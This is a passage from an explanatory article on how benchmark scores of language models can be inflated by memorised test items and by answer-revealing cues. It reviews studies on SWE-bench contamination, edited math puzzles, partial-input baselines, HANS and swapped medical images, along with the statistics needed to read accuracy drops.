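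OpenAI used GPT-5 to question the model under test. For each task, GPT-5 received the description, the human fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to draw out task-specific details. A judge model rated how much new information each reply contained. In strong cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much itself.

All three models reproduced details of some tasks. GPT-5.2 received the hint that a login function in Django, a web framework, shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. It wrote out the real fix, including the check for a missing password, which the hint didn't mention. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the code word for word. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash produced the exact rule for valid usernames that the fix had introduced. OpenAI published examples like these but no count of contaminated tasks, so it is unclear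 how much the models' scores depend on memory.

GPT-5.2 probably did rely on memory to solve another Django task. The tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned that an `edit_only` parameter had perhaps arrived in version 4.1 or 4.2. This was one of 31 tasks GPT-5.2 solved that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

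Flawed tests are a separate problem, which the `edit_only` task also shows. OpenAI had engineers review the 138 tasks that its older model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. Some tests reject correct fixes over a detail such as a function's name. Others check for things the description doesn't mention. In one task, the tests cover three bugs but the description covers only one.

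Because of these flaws, a model that has memorised the expected name can pass a task that an equally capable model fails. About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. If no model could pass any of them without memorisation, the highest possible score without it would be about 84%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%.

OpenAI has stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Its probing also found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro, but it was rarer and milder, and no model produced a complete fix word for word. That result applies only to the models OpenAI tested in early 2026. Developers of later models would have to repeat the check, since public tasks can still end up in training data.

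### Comparing old questions with fresh ones

A model can't have memorised a question written after its training ended. If it does worse on new questions than on old ones, it may have memorised the old ones, but the new questions may also be harder.

The AIME has new problems every year, so it can be used to test this. Averaged over 16 attempts at each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 18.3% on AIME 2024 and 6.9% on AIME 2025. Contamination could explain the drop, since the recitation test showed that the model remembered some of the 2024 problems. But the 2025 problems may also have been harder for models of this size. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 5.4% to 0.4%, although the base Llama model couldn't complete any 2024 problem from its first 60%. When Wu and colleagues took only Qwen's most likely answer to each problem, it got 4 right in 2024 and 5 in 2025. There are only 30 problems a year,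 so a difference of a few means little.

Comparing a model with others can show whether a gap in its scores reflects the difficulty of the problems. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models on 279 hard problems from the MATH dataset, 164 from its training set and 115 from its test set. MetaMath-13B, a small model specialised in mathematics, got 32.3% of the training problems right but only 5.2% of the test problems. Google's Gemma-2-9B got 28.1% and 27.0%, so the test problems were not much harder in general. MetaMath-13B's gap must therefore come mostly from something particular to that model, most likely exposure to the training problems. Its advantage on those problems disappeared after minor edits that left the solution method valid. It got 7.3% of the edited training problems right and 7.8% of the edited test problems.

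This comparison assumes that the second model hasn't seen the old questions, or has seen both groups equally often. It also assumes that any difference in difficulty affects both models about equally, which is more plausible if their overall scores are similar.

Fresh test questions can hide contamination if they are easier than the benchmark. Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, used MMLU, a public multiple-choice benchmark with 57 subjects, and a private set of university entrance questions that had never been online. OpenAI's o3-mini got 89% on the English version of MMLU and 92% on the private set. An examiner with only those scores would see no sign of contamination, even if the model had memorised parts of MMLU.

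Fresh questions also do little to expose templates. The trick from the first section for products like 43 × 47 works on 62 × 68 even if the model has never seen that pair. To catch a model that uses the trick blindly, the examiner needs a question where the trick fails, such as 43 × 48.

### Editing a question so that the old solution fails

A perturbation is a controlled edit to a question, and the examiner knows how the edit affects the correct answer. Huang and colleagues had 12 PhD students with strong mathematical backgrounds make "hard" perturbations to the 279 problems. The students changed as few words as possible, but chose the changes so that the original method would fail.

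In one of the original problems, ten people sit at a round table and three of them, chosen at random, give a presentation. What is the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats? There are 120 ways to choose three people out of ten. Ten of these are consecutive, one for each person who could be in the middle, so the answer is 10/120 = 1/12.

In the edited version, the three present in a specific order, so there are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 possible selections. The second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. The second can be any of the ten people, and the other two must be that person's neighbours, in either order. That gives 20 selections and a probability of 20/720 = 1/36.

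Claude 3.5 Sonnet restated the new condition correctly, but then concluded that it only required three consecutive seats and answered 1/12. It overlooked that the second presenter has to be in the middle. It solved the edited problem in half of 20 attempts, and Huang and colleagues attribute 30% of its mistakes to treating it like the original problem.

All 18 models did worse on the hard edits than on the originals. OpenAI's o1-mini fell from 94.3% to 78.5%, and GPT-4o from 67.0% to 39.4%. But the hard edits also require more difficult mathematics, which would lower scores even without memorisation. To separate the two causes, Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong solutions from each of two models, all to problems that the model could solve in an easier version. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorisation, though samples this small give only rough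 estimates.

The models seldom repeated the original answer, and for 15 of the 18 this accounted for less than a tenth of the errors. More often they ignored the changed condition or used a technique that no longer applied. Showing a model the original problem and its solution helped with some edited problems but misled it on others, and most models gained less than five points overall.

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, avoided most of the difficulty problem by using children's puzzles. Their benchmark, RoR-Bench, has 158 pairs of short text problems in Chinese and 57 pairs with pictures. In one pair, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, so they meet after about 2 hours and 18 minutes. In the edited version, they drive away from each other and never meet, but OpenAI's o1 still worked out a meeting time. Across the text problems,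 o1 scored 86.1% on the originals and 29.9% on the edited versions, and DeepSeek-R1 fell from 86.5% to 22.7%.

A model might reasonably take such an edit for a typing error, since people who ask when two cars will meet usually mean cars that do. Yan and colleagues tested this by telling the models that the problems were correct and should be read literally. o1's score on the edited problems rose to 41.0%, less than half its score on the original problems. The average gap between original and edited problems narrowed only from 52 to 47 points. Some models also did worse on the original problems when given the instruction, with Gemini 2.0 Pro falling from 81.9% to 44.4%. Yan and colleagues noticed that models often became too strict about wording, for instance objecting that a question about a fair game didn't define "fair".

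Some of the failures may come from a general tendency to treat every question as answerable. The correct response to 32 of the edited text problems is that there is no solution, and no model scored above 15% on these. When Yan and colleagues added the instruction and one example of an unsolvable problem, GPT-4.5's score rose from 13% to 58%, but DeepSeek-R1's rose only from 3% to 11%. GPT-4.5 could evidently identify many unsolvable problems once the prompt indicated that they might appear, so its earlier errors seem to come more from this tendency than from memorisation of particular puzzles.

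### "None of the other answers"

For multiple-choice questions, a program can do the editing. Sánchez Salido and colleagues replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then became the correct choice. A model that had only learned to associate a question with its correct option would no longer find that option. Relative to the original scores, accuracy fell by an average of 57% on MMLU and 50% on the private questions.

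The fall on the private questions can't come from memorised answers, because those questions had never been public. Most of the fall on MMLU probably has other causes too. Sánchez Salido and colleagues note that "none of the others" is a common option in ordinary tests but rarely the right one, so models may have learned to avoid it. GPT-3.5 Turbo got 9% on the edited MMLU questions, far below the roughly 25% expected from guessing.

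The edit can also fail to detect a memorised answer. Applied to 37 × 48, it leaves the options 1,736, 1,779, 1,876 and "none of the other answers". Program B would look up 1,776 and not find it among the options. With one more line of code that chooses "none" in that case, it would pass without multiplying. Program C would pass with the same extra line, because taking the most common digit in each position of the three remaining numbers still gives 1,776.

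Someone also has to check that the new option is correct. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* describes the same edit on 100 medical exam questions. After a clinician reviewed them, 68 made up the final test set. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* adds the precaution of editing only questions that the model has already answered correctly, because otherwise a gap in medical knowledge could be mistaken for a failure of reasoning.

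GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet took all three kinds of edited test, although not necessarily in the same versions.

| Test | GPT-4o, original → edited | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, original → edited |
|---|---|---|
| Hard edits to MATH problems (Huang and colleagues) | 67% → 39% | 65% → 39% |
| Edited children's puzzles (Yan and colleagues) | 73% → 21% | 70% → 22% |
| "None of the other answers" on MMLU in English (Sánchez Salido and colleagues) | 84% → 58% | 86% → 40% |

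The two models are nearly tied on the first two tests but 18 points apart on the third. If the third test measured a general reliance on memory, we would expect a similar gap on the first two. A difference in how readily the two models choose "none" would explain the pattern better.

All of these scores come from models from early 2025 or before, so they are weak evidence of how large the drops would be for models of late 2026. *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2026) summarises later work and reports much smaller drops for recent models trained specifically to reason. It also reports that a model's size was a poor predictor of how much its score dropped.

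### Remembering a problem and being able to solve it

A model may remember a problem and still be able to solve it. Reciting the question shows only that the model has seen it. To find out whether the model's score depends on memory, an examiner can change the numbers in the questions it recites. MetaMath-13B lost most of its score on the MATH training problems after such edits, so it had depended heavily on the original versions. On the full set of 279 problems, o1-mini correctly answered 94.3% of the originals and 95.0% of the versions with minor edits, so its score did not depend on remembering the original answers.

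A model that fails an edited problem may also still be able to solve it. One of the hard edits requires only the smallest whole number that satisfies an equation, while the original problem required every solution. o1-mini answered the edited problem correctly in 15 of 20 attempts. In the other five, it listed all the solutions, as the original problem required. An examiner who had tried the problem only once could have concluded either that o1-mini follows a template or that it reads the question carefully.

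Changing the numbers in a mathematics problem takes a few minutes, but varying a SWE-bench task means planting a comparable bug in the code and writing new tests for it. That is probably why OpenAI's audit went no further than showing that the models had seen the fixes.

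## Finding cues in the dataset that give the answer away

A model can get full marks without having memorised the questions and without the ability they are meant to test. Program C, for example, stores no questions and gets the answer from cues in the options. An examiner can look for such cues with a partial-input test, which withholds a part of the question that should be necessary and checks whether the score stays above chance. If the examiner suspects a particular cue, they can also remove it without changing the right answer, or write questions in which it points to a wrong one.

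### How cues get into a dataset

Much of the early evidence comes from natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). For SNLI, a dataset of 570,000 such pairs, crowd workers received photo captions as premises and wrote a hypothesis for each label.

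*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) found that the workers had relied on a few quick methods. For a contradiction, they often negated something or wrote that someone was sleeping. For a neutral sentence, they added a purpose or a detail that the caption didn't mention. For an entailment, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". The instructions may have encouraged this, since the sample premise was about two dogs running through a field and the sample entailment was "There are animals outdoors". Both "animal" and "outdoors" were among the five words that most strongly indicated entailment. "Cat" indicated contradiction, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs.

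Each of these sentences is fine on its own, so someone checking the pairs one by one would approve them. The pattern appears only across many pairs, which is what a model is trained on.

Sentences written by language models have the same problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers could predict the labels of model-written pairs from the hypothesis alone. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences did much better on other models' sentences than on SNLI, so different models' sentences seem to contain similar cues.

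In multiple-choice tests, the right option is often longer because the writer takes care to make it precise. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checked six sets of medical questions with images. The right option was the single longest in 38.5% of questions in MedThinkVQA, where chance would give at most 20%, but in only 14.8% of questions in MedXpertQA-MM. Writers also give wrong options away with words like "always" and "never", which rarely suit a true medical statement.

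Other cues come from data collection, as with the pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise the hospital. Wang and colleagues cite chest X-ray work by Zech and colleagues (2018) on pneumonia and DeGrave and colleagues (2021) on COVID-19 as evidence that models can detect the site or the imaging process instead of the illness.

### Withholding part of the question

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the classic procedure. The examiner decides which part of the question to keep, cuts every training and test example down to that part, trains a model from scratch on what is left, and tests it. If the model scores well above chance, that part of the question contains cues to the answer.

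When Gururangan and colleagues did this with SNLI, a simple classifier given only the hypotheses, as counts of words and word pairs, got 67.0% of the labels right. Always giving the most common label would have scored 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied texts, the classifier got about 53%, against a baseline of about 35%.

Gururangan and colleagues conclude that artifacts are enough to classify two thirds of SNLI correctly, but some of those correct answers must be lucky guesses. Suppose cues determine the answer to a share s of the questions and the classifier gets 34.3% of the rest right by guessing. Then s + (1 − s) × 0.343 = 0.67, which gives s = 0.50. Half the questions is still a lot, but this is a rough estimate because most cues make an answer more likely without determining it.

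Current models can attempt a question without special training, so an examiner can just leave out the image. Wang and colleagues did this with 7,706 questions from the six medical sets. They averaged the results over 13 configurations of open models, counting the same model with and without its reasoning mode as two.

| What the models received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 62.63% |
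| Question and options | 53.96% |
| Image and options | 43.84% |
| Options only | 29.71% |
| Chance | about 22% |

Without the image, the 13 models lost less than nine points. The score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which was not one of the 13, fell from 73.3% to 61.6%. A high score on these questions is therefore weak evidence that a model can read medical images.

Some of the 53.96% comes from real medical knowledge rather than badly written questions. A doctor who reads the patient's history can often name the likely disease before seeing the scan, and a model can do the same. This is a shortcut only because the questions are supposed to test the use of images. The options-only score is harder to explain by medical knowledge. Knowing that one of five diagnoses is more common than the others might help a little, but a person who hasn't read the question should score close to chance.

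Prompting a model with part of the question can also miss cues that training would find. Wang and colleagues trained a small model to guess the answer from the options, the dataset's name, and simple measurements such as each option's length. It scored 38.12% on 3,743 questions unseen in training, and 57.78% on the MedThinkVQA questions. RLVR on similar questions gives a model the same kind of practice, so the trained guesser better indicates what such a model could learn.

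### Cues that a partial-input test misses

A dataset can contain cues even when partial-input scores are close to chance. Suppose the options for 37 × 48 are 1,769, 1,775, 1,776 and 1,782, all of them products of two-digit numbers. Program C's trick no longer works reliably. But a program D could multiply the last digits, 7 × 8 = 56, and pick the option that ends in 6. It would be right whenever only one option has the correct last digit. Because D needs the last digits of both factors, it would score at chance if given only the options, and little better with one factor missing.

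Feng and colleagues built an extreme case from SNLI. They put one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis, so that the two words together determined the label but either word alone predicted it no better than chance. A model that sees both sentences can get every answer right just by reading the code.

They then looked for a natural case. A classifier built on BERT got 70.10% of SNLI right from the hypothesis alone. Adding one word, the last noun of the premise, raised this to 74.6%, which amounts to solving 15% of the questions it had missed. Given the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and the extra word "camera", the classifier correctly answered "contradiction", apparently because the children in similar training captions were smiling at the camera.

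Feng and colleagues call the extra noun an artifact because they consider it useless to a person, which is debatable in some cases. If the hypothesis is that a boy is playing with toys, learning that the premise ends with "train" is a fair reason to lean towards "entailment". The 15% may therefore include some legitimate evidence.

SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset, was built with this kind of test. Its wrong options were chosen to fool a group of classifiers, including some that saw only part of the input. BERT then solved the dataset easily from the full questions. Feng and colleagues conclude that the questions were only hard enough to defeat those particular classifiers.

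### A cue in the dataset and a model that uses it

The main objection to partial-input tests is that a high score shows only that a model could answer without the missing part. A model that receives the whole question may still use all of it. In the classic procedure, the examiner even tests a different model, trained specifically to answer without the premise.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare this with teaching a person from examples that contain cues. A person who never sees the premises has to learn the cues, but one who sees them may learn to do the task properly.

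To find out which happens, they trained RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, on whole SNLI pairs. They then edited premises by hand so that the label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. In one pair, the premise described a girl walking an ox in a green field, and the hypothesis contradicted it by saying she was riding her ox in a desert. They changed the premise so that the ox is carrying her through the Sahara, which makes the hypothesis true. A model that used only the hypothesis would repeat its old answer, which is now wrong.

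RoBERTa got 91% of the ordinary test pairs right and about 73% of the 300 edited ones, so it was clearly using the premise. A simpler model, given both sentences as counts of short word sequences, got only 16% of the edited pairs right. But RoBERTa got only 42% of the 50 pairs that changed from neutral to entailment, compared with 33% for guessing among three labels. Its accuracy was therefore less even than Srikanth and Rudinger suggest when they describe it as consistently above 70%.

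*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extends the experiment to more tasks and datasets, and to models that learn from examples in the prompt. It reports that models given the full question may still rely on the partial cues, depending on the task and the data. An examiner therefore has to test the specific model on whole questions, changing either the cue or the part that should matter.

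### Removing the cue and keeping the answer

Wang and colleagues removed three kinds of cue from their medical questions. Where the right option was the longest, they had GPT-5.4 lengthen one or two wrong options until at least one was five characters longer than the right one. The question, the image, the right answer and the order of the options stayed the same. They also replaced absolute words such as "only" and "never" in wrong options, and edited questions where the right option stood out because of a phrase about location, source or direction. Medical experts reviewed 150 of the edited questions, judged 142 valid and had minor concerns about the other eight.

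They ran 17 model configurations 20 times on each version. The table shows the average changes in percentage points.

| Cue removed | Pairs of questions | Accuracy | Choice of edited wrong option | Choice of other wrong options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right option is the longest | 306 | −6.58 | +9.47 | −2.87 |
| Absolute words in wrong options | 101 | −3.50 | +4.07 | −1.46 |
| Spatial or prepositional phrase | 101 | −4.77 | +2.63 | −0.69 |

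All three drops in accuracy are larger than chance would explain. However, a rewrite can also make a question harder in ways unrelated to the cue, so Wang and colleagues tracked which wrong option the models moved to. If the questions had become harder in general, we would expect the models to choose every wrong option more often. When the rewrite changed the options' length, the models moved to the lengthened option and chose the other wrong options less often than before.

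The longer wording might still have made that option sound more medically plausible. To check this, Wang and colleagues shortened the right option instead, leaving the others unchanged, and this time showed the models only the options. The models chose the right option 6.79 points less often. In 71 cases, it was no longer the longest, and the models chose the new longest option 4.82 points more often, although its text had not changed. Length itself therefore seems to make models more likely to choose an option, even if the shortened answers also lost some convincing detail.

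The evidence on spatial phrases is weaker. Only 46 of the 101 pairs were suitable for tracking, because the edits in the other 55 changed more than the wrong options. The fall in the other wrong options could also be due to chance.

Individual models also differ widely from these averages. Without the length cue, Qwen3.5-2B lost 10.7 points, the larger Qwen3.5-27B lost 6.5, and GPT-5.4 lost 1.8, which is within the margin of error. A cue that strongly affects one model may hardly affect another, so an examiner can't rely on results from a different model.

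The same was true of arrows and circles drawn on the images. After Wang and colleagues erased them from 200 questions, GPT-5.4-mini's score fell by 3.55 points and GPT-5.4's by 0.05. Some models often mentioned the marks in their explanations but did about as well without them.

### Making the cue point the wrong way

Reversing a cue makes its effect much easier to see than removing it does, because a model that follows the reversed cue chooses the wrong answer instead of only losing the cue's help.

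In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that language-inference models answered "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also appeared in the premise. This rule can fail. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" doesn't imply "The doctor paid the actor". But training on MultiNLI rewards the rule, because it gives the right label for 2,158 such pairs in the training set and the wrong label for only 261.

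They wrote templates for a set of 30,000 sentence pairs, called HANS, covering this rule and two narrower versions of it. The rule gives the right answer for half the pairs and the wrong answer for the other half. Four models that had done well on MultiNLI, including BERT, were almost always right on the first half. On the second half, most of their scores were below 10%, although guessing between the two answers would give 50%.

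A score near zero is more informative here than a score of 50%. A model that can't do the task would guess and get about half right, while a model that scores near zero is consistently following something that leads to the wrong answer. An examiner who averaged the two halves of HANS would get a score close to 50% and might conclude that the models were guessing.

BERT got 39% right on pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", but 0% on pairs where the second sentence only swapped the subject and object of the first. Other research had found that BERT could tell subjects from objects, so McCoy and colleagues mostly blame the training data, which did little to make BERT use this ability. Adding examples like those in HANS to the training data reduced these errors.

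Some datasets allow the examiner to reverse every cue at once. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, studied a task in which a model reads a claim and a reason and picks the assumption that connects them. One example claims that Google is not a harmful monopoly because people can choose not to use it. The right assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. BERT's best run answered 77% of the questions correctly, three points below people without training in the task.

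Given only the two assumptions, without the argument, BERT scored 71% at best. One cue was the word "not". In 64% of questions across the whole dataset, it appeared in only one of the two assumptions, and that assumption was right 61% of the time. In the test questions, that assumption was right only 52% of the time, so BERT must have used other cues as well.

Niven and Kao account for the remaining six points by adding the gains from restoring the reason (four points) and the claim (two points). These gains compare only the best of many runs, which makes the sum less convincing. In the median run, restoring the reason lowered the score from 67.5% to 57.4%.

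Their better evidence is a mirrored test set, in which they added a copy of each question with the claim negated, so that the wrong assumption became the right one. For example, when the claim changes from "Google is not a harmful monopoly" to "Google is a harmful monopoly", the right assumption becomes that all other search engines redirect to Google. A model that ignores the claim picks the same assumption both times and is right exactly once, so it scores 50% no matter how many cues the assumptions contain. BERT averaged 50.4% on this set, and its best run got 53%.

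The models in both studies date from 2018 or earlier, so their scores don't show how well current models would do. The mirrored design is still useful because the examiner doesn't have to know what the cues are.

### Swapping the image

The same idea works for images. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, used 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, most asking whether a particular finding was present. They kept each question but swapped in another patient's X-ray, which left the right answer the same in one version of the test and reversed it in the other. A model that reads X-rays perfectly would always keep its answer in the first version and change it in the second.

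| Model | Correct answers that changed when they should have stayed | Correct answers that changed when they should have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |

LLaVA-Med, a medical model, answered "yes" to everything. Mistral changed its answers about as often when the right answer stayed the same as when it changed, so its changes had little to do with the finding. The other three models used the image, but they kept about half of their correct answers when the new X-ray made the opposite answer correct. Some of these errors may come from misreading the new image rather than ignoring it. The five models fell into the same groups on questions from a second collection of X-rays.

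Overall accuracy would have hidden much of this. MedGemma-27B-text, a medical model that received only the questions, scored 55.3% overall, above LLaVA-Med (47.9%) and Mistral (46.6%). On the 452 questions where the finding was always present, it scored 91.8%, higher than any of the three models that used the image. It tended to answer "yes", and a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100% on those questions.

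Lotfinia and colleagues therefore compared balanced accuracy on the questions that need the image. Balanced accuracy is the average of the scores on "yes" cases and "no" cases, so any constant answer gets 50%. Gemma got 63.4% and the text-only model 53.0%. In a separate test on 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%. All of these systems are open models, so the strongest closed ones may do better.

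Swapping the image has an advantage over removing it. When Lotfinia and colleagues replaced every X-ray with the same photograph of a cat, the three language models that used the image either declined to answer or said "no" to questions about findings, so they could be correct only when the answer was "no". An examiner who looked only at accuracy might have attributed these correct answers to cues in the text, when they came from a sensible default of saying "no".

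But swapping in a random image can also mislead. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026) tested versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 100 questions from each of four sets of medical image questions. On the VQA-RAD set, a version trained by RLVR on text alone and a version trained with images both scored 63%. With a plain grey image, the text-only version scored 51% and the image-trained version 44%. With a random image from the same set, though, the text-only version changed 42% of its answers and the image-trained version only 29%.

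Zafar and colleagues interpret an unchanged answer as a sign that the model ignored the image. But for a question like "Is the liver normal?", a model that reads images perfectly would often give the same answer for a different patient. We can't tell whether 29% is low without knowing how often the right answer changed. Lotfinia and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing the new image based on its answer.

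### When filtering pushes a score below chance

Once an examiner has found cues, one remedy is to keep only the questions that models can't answer from part of the input. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set this way, and the best of the three models they tested got 93.4% of the "easy" questions right and 72.7% of the "hard" ones. They warn that filtering can create new cues. If "no" usually signals a contradiction and someone deletes all the contradictions that contain it, "no" becomes a sign that the answer is something else. A model that still follows the old cue will then do worse than chance.

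Wang and colleagues filtered and repaired questions from three of their six sets and kept 1,000 of 4,432 candidates. On this subset, MedQA-MM, the models' accuracy fell to 5.21% without the image and to 12.33% with only the options. Random guessing would score between 20% and 26% on the three original sets, so the models did much worse than chance without the image.

The most likely explanation for the 5.21% figure is how the questions were selected. A model that guesses on 1,000 five-option questions with no cues gets about 200 right. If the examiner discards those 200, the model's score on the other 800 is zero, although those questions haven't changed. Fresh random guesses would bring the score back to about 20%, but models tend to repeat their answers, and similar models tend to make similar mistakes. Wang and colleagues chose questions partly by scoring their difficulty and dependence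 on the image. If that scoring used answers from the tested models or similar ones, it would produce a figure like 5.21%.

Abstention could lower the score further, because Wang and colleagues count an output as wrong if they can't extract an answer from it, and a model that receives no image may decline to choose. In the X-ray study, the text-only model declined 251 of 696 questions about report sentences, and counting its refusals as wrong lowered its overall score from 55.3% to 49.8%. But a guessing model that would otherwise score 20% would have to leave about three quarters of the questions unanswered to fall to 5.21% through abstention alone. Across the six full sets, only 2.06% of outputs had no readable answer, so abstention probably explains little of the drop unless refusals were far more common on the filtered questions.

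The models scored 26.59% on MedQA-MM when given the image, the question and the options. That is only a few points better than guessing, so the 21-point gap between this score and 5.21% does not show how much the image helped. The models did slightly better, at 28.47%, with the image and the options but no question.

Filtering for difficulty also tends to keep faulty questions, because models often get those wrong too. A panel of medical experts sorted 70 errors on MedQA-MM by main cause and attributed 29 to problems with the question or the data. That sample is too small to estimate how many of the 1,000 questions are faulty, but the result is a reason to have experts check a filtered set before using it.

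Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing a cue across the labels, much as the mirrored argument set does, instead of deleting the questions that contain it. If a set has already been filtered, an examiner can rerun the partial-input test with models that weren't used to filter it and report refusals separately. If the filtering caused the low score, the new score should be closer to chance.

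## Changing surface details and reading the drop in accuracy

An examiner can also edit details that shouldn't matter and see whether the model still answers correctly. A model that does long multiplication on 37 × 48 should also be able to solve 46 × 73, whatever story surrounds the numbers. If its accuracy falls, some of its original answers may have depended on the details. The original method should still work after these edits, unlike after Huang and colleagues' hard edits, which made it fail.

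Chance, harder arithmetic, ambiguous wording and refusals can also lower scores, so most of the work in interpreting a drop is ruling them out.

### Choosing edits that leave the method intact

The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), a competition built on mathematics problems, uses fairly typical edits, such as rewording a problem, renaming its people or variables, moving it to another setting, and adding typos or irrelevant information. Other examiners change the numbers or the layout.

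An examiner can change a problem's numbers safely by writing a template with a formula for the answer. *LPDS* (Mondorf, Bell and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one such template about a cook preparing shrimps. In one version, she has 90 shrimps, peels 6 a minute, and sautés them in batches of 30 that take 10 minutes each. Peeling takes 90/6 = 15 minutes and the three batches take 3 × 10 = 30 minutes, so the answer is 45 minutes. The template allows only totals divisible by both the peeling rate and the batch size. Without that rule, a program might choose a batch size of 40. The 90 shrimps would then make 2.25 batches, and the right answer would depend on whether a quarter of a batch takes 2.5 minutes or the full 10.

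The same template also allows 15 shrimps a minute, batches of 45 that take 17 minutes, and 180 shrimps in total, which makes the answer 12 + 4 × 17 = 80. A small model that sometimes gets 4 × 17 wrong but never 3 × 10 would lose accuracy on this version even if it used no shortcut.

Rewording can go wrong in less obvious ways. *GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) gives two versions of a shopping problem. In the first, Arjun takes $1,100 to a shop, buys four crackers at $0.25 each and some pretzels at $1 each, and has $11 left, so he bought 1,088 pretzels. In the second, Priya "spent $1100" on fruit baskets at 25 cents each and vegetable baskets at 100 cents each. She bought four fruit baskets and ended up with 1% of her money. The paper presents the second version as harder because the solver has to convert the percentage. But if Priya really spent $1,100, she bought 1,099 vegetable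 baskets. If the answer key has 1,088, a model that takes "spent" literally will be marked wrong.

Automatic checks catch some of these errors. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) requires the numbers and the answer to stay the same, and uses language models to check that most kinds of edit preserve the meaning. Human review is still worthwhile. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind benchmark built from families of closely related easy questions. The researchers kept 251 families in which at least three of four people had solved the first question. A further audit removed 115 of these families for faults such as ambiguity, wrong answer keys, or edits that changed the task.

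The size of an edit doesn't show how much harder it makes a problem. *VeRA* (2026) scored edits to AIME problems from 0 to 1 by how much the numbers and text changed. The average score was 0.28 for the 2024 problems and 0.30 for the 2025 ones, but accuracy fell twice as much on the 2024 problems. The edits may have made those problems harder, or the models may have remembered more of the originals.

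Making the same kinds of edit to fresh problems can help separate these explanations. If accuracy falls by 12 points on the old problems and 4 on the fresh ones, added difficulty from the edits could account for 4 points, leaving 8 for familiarity with the old problems. The comparison cannot detect reliance on cues that both sets share.

### GSM-Symbolic

The best-known test of this kind is now mainly of historical interest. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school word problems, into templates like the one about the cook and generated 50 versions of each. They reported lower accuracy on these versions than on the originals across 25 models. In a separate set, they added a sentence that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer, and accuracy fell by up to 65%. They hypothesized that language models could not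 reason logically and were reproducing reasoning steps from their training data.

Critics soon objected to the statistics. *Towards more rigorous evaluations* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2024) used the paper as a case study in why language model evaluations need basic significance tests.

### Counting the answers that changed

Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 original questions right and 84 of the edited versions. An examiner can compare each original with its edited version. Suppose 8 answers went from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right. The results for the other 90 pairs didn't change, so they don't show whether the edits tend to raise or lower accuracy.

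If the edits made no difference, each of the 10 changes would be as likely to be from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The chance of 8 or more going from right to wrong would be (45 + 10 + 1)/1,024, or about 5.5%. Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives a p-value of about 0.11. This is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the six-point drop could be due to chance.

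If 6 answers had turned wrong and none had turned right, the scores would still be 90 and 84, but the p-value would be 2 × (1/2)^6, or about 0.03. A paper that reports only the two scores therefore leaves out how many answers changed in each direction, which a reader needs to judge the drop.

A p-value of 0.11 doesn't show that the model is robust either. An approximate 95% interval for the drop runs from zero to 12 points, so a test with 100 questions can miss a drop that matters.

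The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent and that chance variation in the model's answers doesn't favour one set. A model that answers partly at random will change some answers even when it gets the same question twice, so the examiner should run the originals more than once. The examiner can also create a drop by selecting only questions the model got right on one attempt. If the model has a 90% chance of getting each question right, its score on the selected questions starts at 100% but will be about 90% on the next attempt, even if the questions are unchanged.

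### Re-evaluating GSM-Symbolic

GSM-Symbolic has 50 new versions of each original problem, so its pairs are not independent. A model that cannot do the shrimp problem will probably fail on many of its versions. If the results on two versions of the same problem have a correlation of 0.5, the 5,000 questions measure average accuracy about as precisely as 196 unrelated questions would (5,000/(1 + 49 × 0.5)).

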